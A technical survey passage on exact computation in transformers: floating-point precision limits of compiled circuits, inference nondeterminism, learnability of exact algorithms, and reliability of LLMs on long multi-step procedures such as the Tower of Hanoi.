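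*WASM Interpreter Transformer* stores its 258,000 weights in FP32, so it would have the 4,096-address limit if it uses unmodified quadratic keys. On austegard.com, Austegard reports the speed of a search through 50,000 entries but not the number format. If those entries had consecutive addresses, FP32 could not have distinguished them all. His test programs were too small to reveal this problem, so matching traces do not rule it out.

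Percepta's running sums are less vulnerable to rounding. Each sum is computed by multiplying an average by the number of tokens, $t$. If the software keeps an exact total and divides it by $t$ to get the average, the calculation rounds once in the division and once in the multiplication. In FP32, the combined error stays below one half for sums up to about four million, if the trace is shorter than 16.7 million tokens so that $t$ is exact. A stack depth should never come close to four million.

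Loom avoids large scores by writing addresses as sequences of +1 and −1. With 32 digits, enough for more than four billion addresses, the right address would score 32 and the nearest wrong one 30, and BF16 represents both exactly. But each key would then need 32 numbers, and Percepta's fast search works well only with keys of two or three. It uses two-number keys, which limit its address range.

### Keeping every sum exact

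Chawla and Dhiman avoid rounding in their story generator by keeping its sums within the range where BF16 represents every whole number exactly. Every partial total must stay within this range, as well as the final total, because each addition can round. In BF16, 256 + 1 + 1 equals 256 because each added 1 is rounded away, whereas 1 + 1 + 256 equals 258.

Chawla and Dhiman split the sums in the generator's later hidden layers so that each part has at most 256 positive weights and 256 negative ones. The inputs in these layers are 0 or 1 and the weights are −1, 0 or 1, so a running total stays between −256 and 256 whatever order the hardware adds the terms in.

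Choosing the next character requires similar care, because the circuit compares scores by subtracting them. Chawla and Dhiman limit each score to between −128 and 128, so no difference exceeds 256. The fixed offsets that reduce repetition can change a score by up to 16, so training keeps the original scores between −112 and 112.

These limits hold for every input, so they are stronger evidence for this part of the system than the matching test runs. They also rule out an ordinary trained network, because its sums would routinely exceed 256 and require extra circuitry to carry digits between layers.

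Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that low-precision transformers cannot add long lists of numbers or multiply integers of growing length unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. With standard precision, much smaller models are enough. Like the TC⁰ limit, this result applies only to inputs of growing length.

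### Sah's error bounds

Sah's circuits cannot stay within whole numbers because they must divide out the unknown scale that normalization applies, so they rely on correcting errors instead. In a long multiplication, the circuit adds up the digit products in a column, then determines the carry by comparing the sum with thresholds half a unit below each multiple of 10 (9.5, 19.5 and so on). The carry is right if the error in the sum is below one half.

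Sah bounds this error by adding up its sources. They include the spacing between the units that perform the division, the limited length of that row of units, rounding inside each unit, rounding as the hardware adds up to 39 of them, and rounding of the final result. All of these grow in proportion to the column sum. For sums up to 81, the worst cases are:

| Arithmetic | Largest possible error | Are carries guaranteed? |
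|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.15 | Yes |
| FP32, with weights stored in BF16 | 0.24 | Yes |
| TF32 | 0.31 | Yes, for sums up to 133 |
| BF16, with terms added in FP32 | 1.43 | Only for sums up to 28 |
| BF16, with terms added one by one in BF16 | 6.64 to 14.70 | No |

TF32 is an Nvidia format with the range of FP32 but only 11 significant binary digits. BF16 has little room for error in the larger sums because its numbers are 0.5 apart between 64 and 128.

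Sah examined five wrong products from an earlier version of the Granite circuit, which wrote one digit at a time. For 4262 × 59, it gave 251,448 instead of 251,458, because one carry was too small. For −348 × 29, a wrong carry affected the digits after it, and the circuit gave −9,082 instead of −10,092. The circuit computed all five products correctly in FP32.

In the final version, FP32 raised the circuit's score on the 1,200 problems from 99.17 to 100 percent. Only the circuit needs the extra precision, so the rest of Granite can remain in BF16. On an Nvidia A100, switching the circuit to FP32 increased memory use from 7.89 to 8.93 GiB and the time to process a 2,048-token prompt from 130 to 215 milliseconds.

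Qwen's circuit still got every arithmetic answer right when the host's own weights were compressed to 8 or 4 bits. Compressing the circuit's weights the same way caused errors of 37.4 and 81.0, far above the permitted 0.5. People often compress a whole model before running it, which would break the circuit.

The effect is even larger in a division circuit. Sah reports that the circuit solved all 10,000 test problems in FP32, but only 73.9 percent in TF32 and 56.1 percent in BF16.

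### A proved bound and a clean test

Qwen's arithmetic circuit answered all 1,200 problems correctly in BF16, although Sah could not guarantee its carries in that format. The bound of 1.43 assumes that rounding errors combine in the worst possible way, but in practice many of them cancel. Qwen also receives numbers one digit at a time, which avoids some of the rounding that affects Granite's groups of up to three digits.

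If the 1,200 problems were a random sample, a perfect score would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 400. By contrast, the FP32 bound covers every column sum up to 81, including those that no test produced.

But the bound covers only the carries, and a circuit can fail elsewhere. Sah tested 32 prompts such as `999+1=` without the special token that normally starts Granite's input. Granite scored 71.88 percent in both BF16 and FP32, so more precise arithmetic did not help. The first token in such a prompt has an unusual scale, which can stop the circuit from recognising the number, so it never starts the calculation.

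The proof also depends on how the software calculates exponentials and adds numbers. Sah used scripts to check the constants and test individual cases, but he notes that the proof is not machine-checked. Accuracy jumps to 100 percent in FP32, as he predicted from his analysis, but an independent check would still be valuable.

### Why greedy decoding can vary

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but the scores can vary slightly because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. In Sah's FP32 example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 a hundred times and then subtracting 16,777,216 should give 100, but the hardware returns 0 because each 1 is too small to change the total. Adding the hundred 1s together first would give the correct answer.

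A GPU adds thousands of terms by dividing them among many small processors and combining their partial totals. How it divides them depends on the chip, the software and often the batch size, the number of requests processed together. On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model. Their requests can therefore change how the totals are rounded, and so which of two closely scored tokens the model chooses.

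Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, repeating the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

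He and colleagues fixed this by rewriting the routines for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60 percent longer. That slowdown is acceptable for an audit or a scientific experiment but a serious drawback for a busy public service.

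Sah's 2026 tests show that the problem persists in standard setups. The unmodified Granite solved 41 of 60 word problems one at a time and 42 in batches of eight, because one borderline answer changed.

Rounding can affect compiled circuits too. Qwen's circuit stores some marks as pairs of opposite numbers that should cancel, but they can leave a small remainder if the hardware adds other terms between them. Sah calculates that the worst order of addition could change a token's score by about 0.005, which matters only when two tokens are almost tied. Chawla and Dhiman's hidden layers avoid the problem because their whole-number sums are exact in any order.

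An entire language model can run without floating-point numbers, at least on a very small scale. *int-llm model.mgw*, published under the name nmicic, is a model with 14,272 parameters that generates made-up names for people. It uses only 64-bit integers, in which 48 bits hold the fractional part. According to its documentation, it produces the same 20 names, byte for byte, on desktop processors and several types of microcontroller. The developer also repeated the full training on four computers, including a Raspberry Pi from 2014, and obtained identical weight files. The model's names are limited to eight characters, so it provides little evidence of the computing resources a large language model would need to do the same.

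Making a model repeatable does not make it more accurate. A circuit that returns −9,082 for −348 × 29 on every run is repeatable but wrong, since the correct product is −10,092. Outputs that differ can also both be right, as the two versions of Feynman's birthplace were, because Queens is part of New York City.

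## Whether training finds the exact solution

A compiled machine proves that weights for exact execution exist (expressibility), but not that gradient descent would find them, or others that do the same job, from examples (learnability). Austegard's failed attempt to train an interpreter suggests that the gap between the two can be wide, but other researchers have measured it more carefully on small tasks.

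Many of these experiments test length generalization, the ability to succeed on inputs longer than any in the training data. A network trained on 20-digit addition should be able to add 40-digit numbers if it has learned the rule for addition, but it will fail if it has learned patterns specific to short inputs, even if it never made a mistake during training.

### Parity in ALTA

Shaw and colleagues compared three ALTA programs for parity. The first is the left-to-right program described earlier, which finds each neighbour by its position number. The second works the same way but looks one place to the left, so it needs no position numbers. The third, Sum + Modulo, uses an attention head to count the 1s and the feed-forward network to look up whether the count is odd. All three compiled models scored 100 percent on inputs of up to 40 bits.

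Shaw and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on questions and answers of up to 20 bits. They tried eight configurations, with 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and relative or absolute positions. Every one scored 100 percent at the training lengths. On 21 to 40 bits, they scored between 49 and 65 percent, where guessing would score 50.

The models with relative positions succeeded on longer inputs only when these contained no more 1s than the training inputs had. Above that number, they gave the same answer whatever the input. They had apparently learned something like Sum + Modulo with a list of odd counts that stops at 20, so even the 65 percent was not a sign that they had partly learned the general rule.

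In the next experiment, Shaw and colleagues also trained on intermediate steps. They ran each ALTA program on the training inputs, recorded every variable before and after each feed-forward step, and trained the feed-forward network to reproduce the changes. They compiled everything else, including the attention heads, so the network had much less to learn.

| Source of the intermediate steps | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits | More than 20 1s |
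|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential, position numbers | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Sum + Modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| None (best of the eight ordinary runs) | 100% | 65% | 52% |

Intermediate steps therefore helped fully only when short inputs exercised every part of the algorithm. A few bits are enough to use all seven rules of the relative program. The program with position numbers must encode that position 25 comes after position 24, and 20-bit inputs contain no information about that.

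Shaw and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call a set of rules minimal for some training data if deleting any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change an output on that data. Suppose the training loss includes a small penalty on large weights. If the rules are minimal, slightly changing any one compiled weight raises the loss, so training could settle at the compiled weights. If the rules are not minimal, at least one weight affects only the penalty, so shrinking it towards zero lowers the loss. The theorem does not show that training will reach the compiled weights.

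Training also failed to find the exact solution on SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. An ALTA program solves every example but can need 512 layers. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, and the models scored between 1 and 13 percent on the difficult test sets. Extra layers did not help. Even two-layer networks fitted the training data, so a shallow solution existed that did not generalize.

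Addition is more promising. ALTA's addition program still works for numbers of any length after Shaw and colleagues delete the rules that three-digit training problems don't use. Short examples therefore contain the information a learner needs, at least if it also sees the intermediate steps.

### Does training prefer simple programs?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task at every length. RASP-L excludes some operations on position numbers that Zhou and colleagues expected to be hard to learn. Their conjecture is based on the claim that training favours the simplest program that fits the data.

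The parity results complicate that claim. The sequential program has seven rules and the trimmed Sum + Modulo program has 31, yet ordinary training produced behaviour like that of Sum + Modulo. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training favours algorithms that need few layers over those that need few rules. The results show that it matters how simplicity is measured, but they do not refute the RASP-L conjecture, which measures it in a different language.

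Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a theoretical reason to expect simplicity. Most training includes weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Musat's theorem relates the smallest weights that can compute a function $f$ to its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length in bits of the shortest program for it:

$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)} \qquad \text{as } K(f) \to \infty$$

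Here $\theta$ is the list of weights in a looped transformer, $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power $p$, and $\delta$ is the spacing between the values a weight can take. Each non-zero weight therefore adds at least 1 to the left side. If the shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives about 50,000. The result is smaller than the program's length because a non-zero weight stores most of its information in its location, and the number of bits needed to specify a location grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

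A general addition program is much shorter than a table of a million sums, so the theorem somewhat supports the idea that small weights favour general rules. But the theorem compares finished networks and does not describe how gradient descent moves between them. Musat says the connection to universal induction, a theory in which shorter programs have higher prior probability, holds only for global optima, the best possible weights.

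The function $f$ in Musat's formula covers every possible input, but training uses a finite sample. Shaw and colleagues' theorem shows that a penalty on large weights then favours removing any rule that no example in the sample uses. The formula also holds only in the limit of very complex functions, and addition is a simple one. The formula is an interesting result about which networks are small, but it is weak evidence about which networks training finds.

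### A proof that training can reach exact addition

In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove that gradient descent can, with high probability, train two-layer networks to permute bits, add, multiply and run SBN exactly. SBN is a one-instruction computer similar to SUBLEQ.

The training set contains the rules of each algorithm instead of solved problems. Addition requires four examples for each bit position. Three cover the column sums 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1, and the fourth passes a carry to the next position. Adding two 10-bit numbers therefore requires 40 examples, although there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible pairs. A loop outside the network runs the network repeatedly and rounds its output to 0s and 1s each time.

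The proof also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Each rule has its own direction in the input, at right angles to all the others, and the encoding activates the directions of the rules that apply. So if a column contains 1 + 1, the encoding already indicates that, and the network only has to combine the right outputs.

Finally, the analysis assumes that the hidden layer is infinitely wide. In this setting, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, a trained network's average output has an exact formula. For these tasks, it is a weighted sum of the training answers. Take 2 + 3 in two-bit numbers, where two of the eight rules apply. The formula gives each matching example a weight of about 0.56 and each of the others about −0.01. A bit that should be 1 comes out at about 0.55, and a bit that should be 0 comes out just below zero. (The printed theorem swaps these two cases, but the proof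 has them this way round.)

Rounding at zero gives the right answer for the average output across networks, but a single network is too noisy. Outputs vary because each network starts from different random weights. For 2 + 3, the typical scatter calculated from the formulas is about 0.09, many times the margin of 0.01. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore average the outputs of many independently trained networks. About 3,800 networks are enough, by their bound, to get every bit of this step right with 99 percent confidence. The number required grows roughly with the square of the bit length.

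The experiments tested real networks only on permutation, the easiest of the four tasks. Each network had 50,000 hidden units, and the inputs had between 5 and 30 bits. With enough networks in the average, accuracy was perfect at every input size tested. Addition and multiplication would have needed more computing power than was available.

This result proves learnability, but under conditions far from ordinary training. A language model gets correlated examples instead of isolated rules, has a finite width and usually runs as a single network. Back de Luca and colleagues also fix the memory size in advance, so longer numbers need retraining and the result does not show length generalization. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to networks that apply the same small learned component at every node of a graph, which suits algorithms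 such as breadth-first search.

### How far length generalization has come

Random tests can make a learned algorithm look better than it is. The Neural GPU, a 2015 design, learned binary arithmetic and worked on random numbers 100 times as long as those in training. In later tests, it failed on long carries and on symmetric inputs. Random problems rarely contain very long carries, so the original tests missed the carry failures.

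Transformers have had less success. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that the best earlier transformers could do arithmetic on inputs two to seven times as long as those in training, with accuracy falling quickly beyond that. It cites, among other works, Turing Programs (Hou and colleagues, 2024), a method that trains a transformer to write out its work like the steps of a Turing machine. *The Imitation Game* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on similar traces and adds an explicit step that fetches the data each operation needs.

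Recent experiments still find failures on short problems. All six architectures in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reached 100 percent on additions of one to eight digits, measured one token at a time with the correct earlier tokens supplied, but their accuracy fell on longer numbers. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers that wrote out intermediate steps scored almost exactly at chance on inputs twice the training length, in tests with moduli of 15 and 20. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that standard transformers struggle to extend even binary addition unless the input includes index hints, labels that show which digits belong together.

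The strongest results of 2026 look very different:

| Learned system | Training limit | Longest test | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent controller, addition | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 100% |
| Recurrent controller, multiplication | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% |
| Recurrent controller, universal interpreter | 5 symbols | 500 symbols | 100% |
| Transformer running MicroPy programs | 128 trace lines | 7,552 trace lines | 100% of tokens |
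| Looped transformer, nested expressions | Depth 2 | Depth 30 | 100% |

The first three rows come from Papazov and colleagues, who used small recurrent networks rather than transformers. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next. At each step, these networks read one cell of an unlimited grid, write a symbol and move. Because the grid stores the numbers, the hidden state only has to hold things such as the current carry. Adding 5,000-digit numbers therefore takes the same few operations as adding three-digit ones, repeated many more times.

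The training data are traces of an expert program that record what it read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. These traces give less information than ALTA's intermediate steps. They still give much more than questions and answers, and Papazov and colleagues argue that this difference is fundamental. They cite Gold's 1967 theorem that no learner can identify every computable function from input-output examples alone, however many it gets. They proved in earlier work that traces of this kind remove that barrier in principle.

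Very few traces were enough for most tasks: 25 for binary addition, 100 for binary multiplication and 250 for decimal addition. Decimal multiplication took 10,000. The universal interpreter, which simulates any Turing machine whose description is on the grid, has 4,335 weights and learned from 75 traces of five machines. It also ran five machines that were not in its training data.

The tests guard against the Neural GPU's problem. At each length, Papazov and colleagues used ten random pairs of numbers and every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777…7 and 333…3. A network passed only if every action in every run matched the expert's. Ten random pairs is a small sample, but multiplying one pair of long numbers tests a very large number of actions.

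The closest learned counterpart to Percepta's interpreter is a transformer trained to run MicroPy, a very small programming language with procedures, conditions, recursion and changeable memory. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the language, in which every step of a program either looks something up or simplifies one expression. Xu, Yang and colleagues trained a standard transformer with 59.5 million parameters on individual steps from random, meaningless programs, some generated specifically to produce rare situations. The model then ran human-written programs for binary addition, multiplication and logic puzzles without producing a wrong token.

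The traces were up to 59 times as long as those in training, but the transformer never had to read a long trace. Software outside the network applies each predicted step and builds the next input. When a sub-calculation is finished, the software deletes the intermediate steps and keeps only the result. This method, PENCIL, lets a long program run within a window of 4,096 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the network can repeat its steps reliably for a very long time, but it cannot run a program whose current state is too large for the window.

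Training took a lot of compute for such a small model, since the reported settings imply that it processed about 490 billion tokens. The model also has over 900 times as many parameters as the seven layers of Percepta's transformer, although the two run different languages. Austegard's training run was much smaller, so this model is the best evidence so far that a transformer can learn to be an interpreter. The evidence that it is exact still comes only from tests. Nobody has shown from the weights that every lookup works in every state that fits into the window.

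Theory suggests why deleting old work helps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study transformers that write out their steps and have to generalize to longer traces than they trained on. With standard position encodings and a fixed set of tokens, such transformers cannot learn to solve problems beyond TC⁰ in a way that generalizes to longer traces, even though some weights could solve them. The main obstacles are repeated copying and finding the last occurrence of a value, which Percepta's machine also has to do when it reads the latest write to an address. Kraus and colleagues overcome both obstacles by letting the vocabulary grow with the problem, so that extra tokens can serve as signposts.

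The last row of the table comes from *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), which trained tiny looped transformers on modular arithmetic, Boolean logic and operations on lists. The training expressions had at most two levels of nesting. The models solved all 100 test problems at every depth from 3 to 30, and the longest arithmetic problem had 18,085 tokens. Each task had ten training runs with different random starting weights. The published loss curves include only the runs that converged, so it is unclear how often training succeeds.

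### From learned weights to a readable program

Papazov and colleagues go beyond testing by extracting a finite-state program from each trained network. In one version, the network's weights represent the probability of moving from each internal state to each other state, and always taking the most likely move produces the program. They prove that the extracted programs are equivalent to the expert's for binary and decimal arithmetic and for universal simulation, so the extracted programs execute these tasks exactly on inputs of any length.

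The proofs hold unconditionally for the extracted programs. For the networks themselves, they depend on assumptions about the stability of the hidden states, which Papazov and colleagues support with experiments. A user who wants the unconditional guarantee can therefore run the extracted program and discard the network. The method also required an expert program to generate the traces, so it recovered known algorithms rather than discovering new ones.

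*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman et al., 2023) describes a transformer designed to be readable from the start. Its residual stream is divided into separate named variables, and each attention head reads only particular ones. During training, each head's choice of variables is soft, so gradient descent can adjust it. Afterwards, the software fixes each choice and prints the result as a Python program. Training isn't guaranteed to find a correct program, but a person can read the one it finds and look for mistakes.

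*Program-as-Weights* uses programming terms for almost the opposite purpose. A learned "compiler" with 4 billion parameters takes a description, such as "classify if this is urgent", and generates about 38.5 million LoRA weights for a small language model. The generated weights are no more readable than any other learned weights.

These modules produced the expected answer on 73.78 percent of a test set called FuzzyBench. The same 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 9.84 percent with an ordinary prompt, and a prompted 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.70 percent. The result is impressive for such a small model, but the modules still failed on about a quarter of the test set, an error rate that would make a calculator useless.

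The tasks have no exact reference implementation. GPT-5.2 wrote the expected answers, and the test set keeps only those on which a second language model agreed. People who answered 100 of the questions from the original descriptions matched 92 of the expected answers. In a sample of 100 tasks, generated Python programs failed all four test examples on 33 of them. The learned modules got 63.6 percent of the examples from those 33 tasks right. This comparison covers only tasks on which Python failed, so it does not show which method is better overall.

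## How reliably general language models execute long procedures

A general language model can carry out a procedure described in a prompt by writing out the steps as text, without a compiled circuit or an outside tool. Unlike the transformer that learned to run MicroPy, it usually has no special training for that procedure. Current models get most simple steps right, but even a very small error rate per step can make a mistake likely over a long procedure.

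### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting $n$ steps right is then $p^n$. With 99.99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of getting all 10,000 steps of a procedure right is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37 percent.

The formula also gives the per-step accuracy a task requires. For a 99 percent chance of finishing a million steps, $p$ must be at least $0.99^{1/1{,}000{,}000}$, which allows about one error in 100 million steps.

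Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find a model's horizon, the number of steps at which its chance of success falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Chance of completing 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 693 | 0.005% |
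| 99.99% | 6,931 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes the horizon, the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate, about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short benchmarks can make progress appear to slow down when it has not.

### When steps are not independent

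The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that errors are independent. If errors cluster, the average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a model misreads the instructions in one run out of 100 and then gets 1 percent of the steps in that run wrong, but makes no errors in the other 99. Its average accuracy is still 99.99 percent, yet it completes 99 percent of its 10,000-step runs correctly, instead of the 37 percent the formula gives.

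Errors can also cluster at particular steps. *LEAD* (2026) tested language models on long puzzles without tools and found that most errors fell on a few hard steps. If ten steps in a 10,000-step procedure each fail 10 percent of the time, the procedure succeeds only about 35 percent of the time even if the other steps never fail. A test that samples steps at random could easily miss those ten.

Self-correction can break the formula in the model's favour, but only if the checks are reliable. Suppose a model makes one error per 1,000 steps, and a check repairs 90 percent of these errors but also spoils one correct step in 1,000. The error rate after checking is

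$$0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0011$$

which is slightly worse than before. Because correct steps are so much more common than errors, a useful check must very rarely raise a false alarm.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. On average, accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5, and the models rarely corrected a wrong first answer.

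### Following a plan without having to invent it

A model that fails a long task may have chosen a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. To test only the second possibility, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the total was 20 and the next word's number was −7, the correct reply was 13.

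In the first experiment, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, that would mean an accuracy of at most about 95.5 percent per turn. The models could look up words and add numbers almost perfectly when they did these tasks separately, so the difficulty came from combining them and keeping the total up to date.

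The models also became less accurate as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the earlier replies contained, the more new ones the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect after a correct history, but also got worse when it contained errors.

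Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because the conversation contains no errors until then. It therefore doesn't reduce the chance of a perfect run. It matters for tasks that tolerate a few errors, because one error can lead to many more.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing older turns from the conversation helped non-thinking models. Asking models to check their previous answers worked less well. It helped Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

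Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn while still getting the right total at least 80 percent of the time:

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

Without written reasoning, even the largest non-thinking models could not get beyond six words. A list of numbers does not have to be added one step at a time, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications and found a similar benefit from written reasoning.

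If GPT-5's error rate was constant, its result implies about one error per 10,000 steps. That is impressive for a general model, but at that rate it would have practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. The estimate is rough because each of the four models had only 20 to 50 runs. Newer models have also replaced all four.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

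Three months earlier, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from tests on puzzles of increasing size. Ordinary models matched or beat thinking models on small puzzles, thinking models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks has $2^D - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were reliable up to five or six disks. Cognizant, the company behind that research, says in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), that the models failed completely beyond about eight.

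Some decline is inevitable, because even at a constant error rate per step, doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success. At such a rate, a model that solved the six-disk puzzle 90 percent of the time would solve the nine-disk puzzle about 42 percent of the time. The reported collapse was steeper, so either errors became more common in longer solutions or the models stopped writing out every move.

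*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Claude Opus according to one of its authors, supports the second explanation. It argues that the models were partly aware of their output limits, and that the scoring did not distinguish between being unable to reason and being unable to print a very long answer. It also says that the scoring did not account for puzzles with no solution, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty.

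Failures on unsolvable puzzles should not count against the models, but every Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution. Output limits matter for the largest towers, since a 15-disk solution would take about 328,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. But a nine-disk solution would take only about 5,000, and Cognizant says that the models failed even when they had enough tokens. Output limits are therefore unlikely to explain the whole collapse.

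The last objection matters most for interpreting the result. The Tower of Hanoi requires repeating a simple rule many times, so a model can follow the right plan and still lose its place. Sinha and colleagues make the same point, noting that the models began by playing correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of unreliable execution than of an inability to reason.

More recent models have done better. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. The models had moderate to high average pass rates on the Tower of Hanoi but failed nearly every Sudoku.

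### A million steps with voting

Meyerson and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi to show that a system can be far more reliable than the model inside it. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning before it answers.

MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The model receives the strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move, and must return the next move and the new positions. It does not receive the rest of the history, so old mistakes and irrelevant text there cannot distract it.

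The system also asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has $k$ more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the right answer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For a model that makes one error per 1,000 moves, this gives:

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving all 20 disks |
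|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes. This calculation requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one, and errors in separate calls to be independent. If a confusing position makes the model give the same wrong move most of the time, more votes make that move more likely to win.

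To reduce such shared errors, MAKER discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or have the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with around 0.1 percent for shorter ones. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never failed on the same move. In the full experiment, a few moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

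A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the expected cost grows as $s \ln s$. Asking for several moves per call would be much more expensive, because separate replies rarely agree on a whole sequence. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

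Every prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the model did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Ordinary software ran the loop, passed on the positions and counted the votes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code could solve the puzzle directly. Their result is strong evidence that voting can make a simple, well-defined step extremely reliable, but it does not show that a language model can manage a million-step procedure by itself.

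Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, where it only slightly extended the runs of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. One likely reason is that all the votes came from the same long conversation and were affected by the same distractions and earlier mistakes, whereas MAKER gives each call a short, clean prompt.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) leaves more of the management to the model. It uses MD5, an algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint through a long series of operations on 32-bit numbers. One model makes 196 calls in the right order and carries four numbers from each call to the next. In the strongest version, other language models perform the operations instead of ordinary code. The paper reports that a model can complete the procedure when it has the right context. A model with 99.9 percent accuracy per call would complete all 196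 about 82 percent of the time. The procedure is therefore a much less demanding test of rare errors than the million-move puzzle.

### Predicting what a program will do

Another way to test execution is to show a model a program and ask for its output. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), Chen, Bucur and colleagues place their work in a line of research that includes *Learning to Execute* (2014) and work on scratchpads (2021). *Learning to Execute* studied neural networks that interpret synthetic programs, and the scratchpad research improved output prediction by letting models write intermediate steps.

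Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), is a 32-billion-parameter language model trained specifically to follow program execution. Between its general training and final tuning, it learned from many records of how variables change after each step of a running Python program. It can simulate a program by writing out such a record.

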